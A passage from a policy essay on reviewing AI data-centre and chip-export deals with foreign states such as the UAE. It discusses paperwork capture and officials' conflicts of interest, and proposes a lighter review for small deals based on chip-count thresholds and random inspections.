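Large companies might also reduce the procedure to paperwork. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that this could happen to rules about how AI companies run themselves, and adds that licensing can favour established firms. Ten million dollars would be a small expense for OpenAI but might deter a start-up.

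The list of risks may omit the one that matters, as a list for Stargate UAE might have omitted missiles. A standard list that always included physical attack would have forced someone to give a numerical estimate of that risk, though the estimate might still have been far too low.

The hardest objection to answer is that officials may have their own interests in a deal. A president whose family had done business with the fund's chairman could pressure the officials who decide. Congress could demand advance notice of the largest deals, as it does for major arms sales, but making a deal public might not stop it. In 2019 Congress voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and Trump vetoed the resolutions. The written assessment would at least show whether officials had overruled it, and their successors could use it when the next batch of chips needed a licence.

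### A lighter version for small deals

Most deals don't justify five months of work. OpenAI's agreement with Estonian schools, for example, needs little more than a published contract and a named person to complain to.

For small data centres, the number of chips is a reasonable test. In May 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk, but thought that the equivalent of more than about 400,000 H100s could put Gulf companies on track to build frontier data centres. Such figures soon become outdated. The largest data centre at the time reportedly had about 200,000 H100s, a tenth of the computing power in the invented deal. A limit of 1% of the largest known cluster would rise as clusters grow, and today it might be around 20,000 H100s.

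Below that limit, the developer would need only the ordinary chip licence and would publish a one-page statement of its stake and its forecasts for the same five events. Inspectors would pick one deal in five at random and check it within a year, so a developer with ten small deals would have an 89% chance of at least one inspection.

A deal would lose this lighter treatment if the state was also buying the developer's shares, or if its army or intelligence services were customers. Officials would also add up all of a developer's deals in the same country over three years. Otherwise, the developer in the invented deal could split its data centre into a hundred small ones and avoid the full review.
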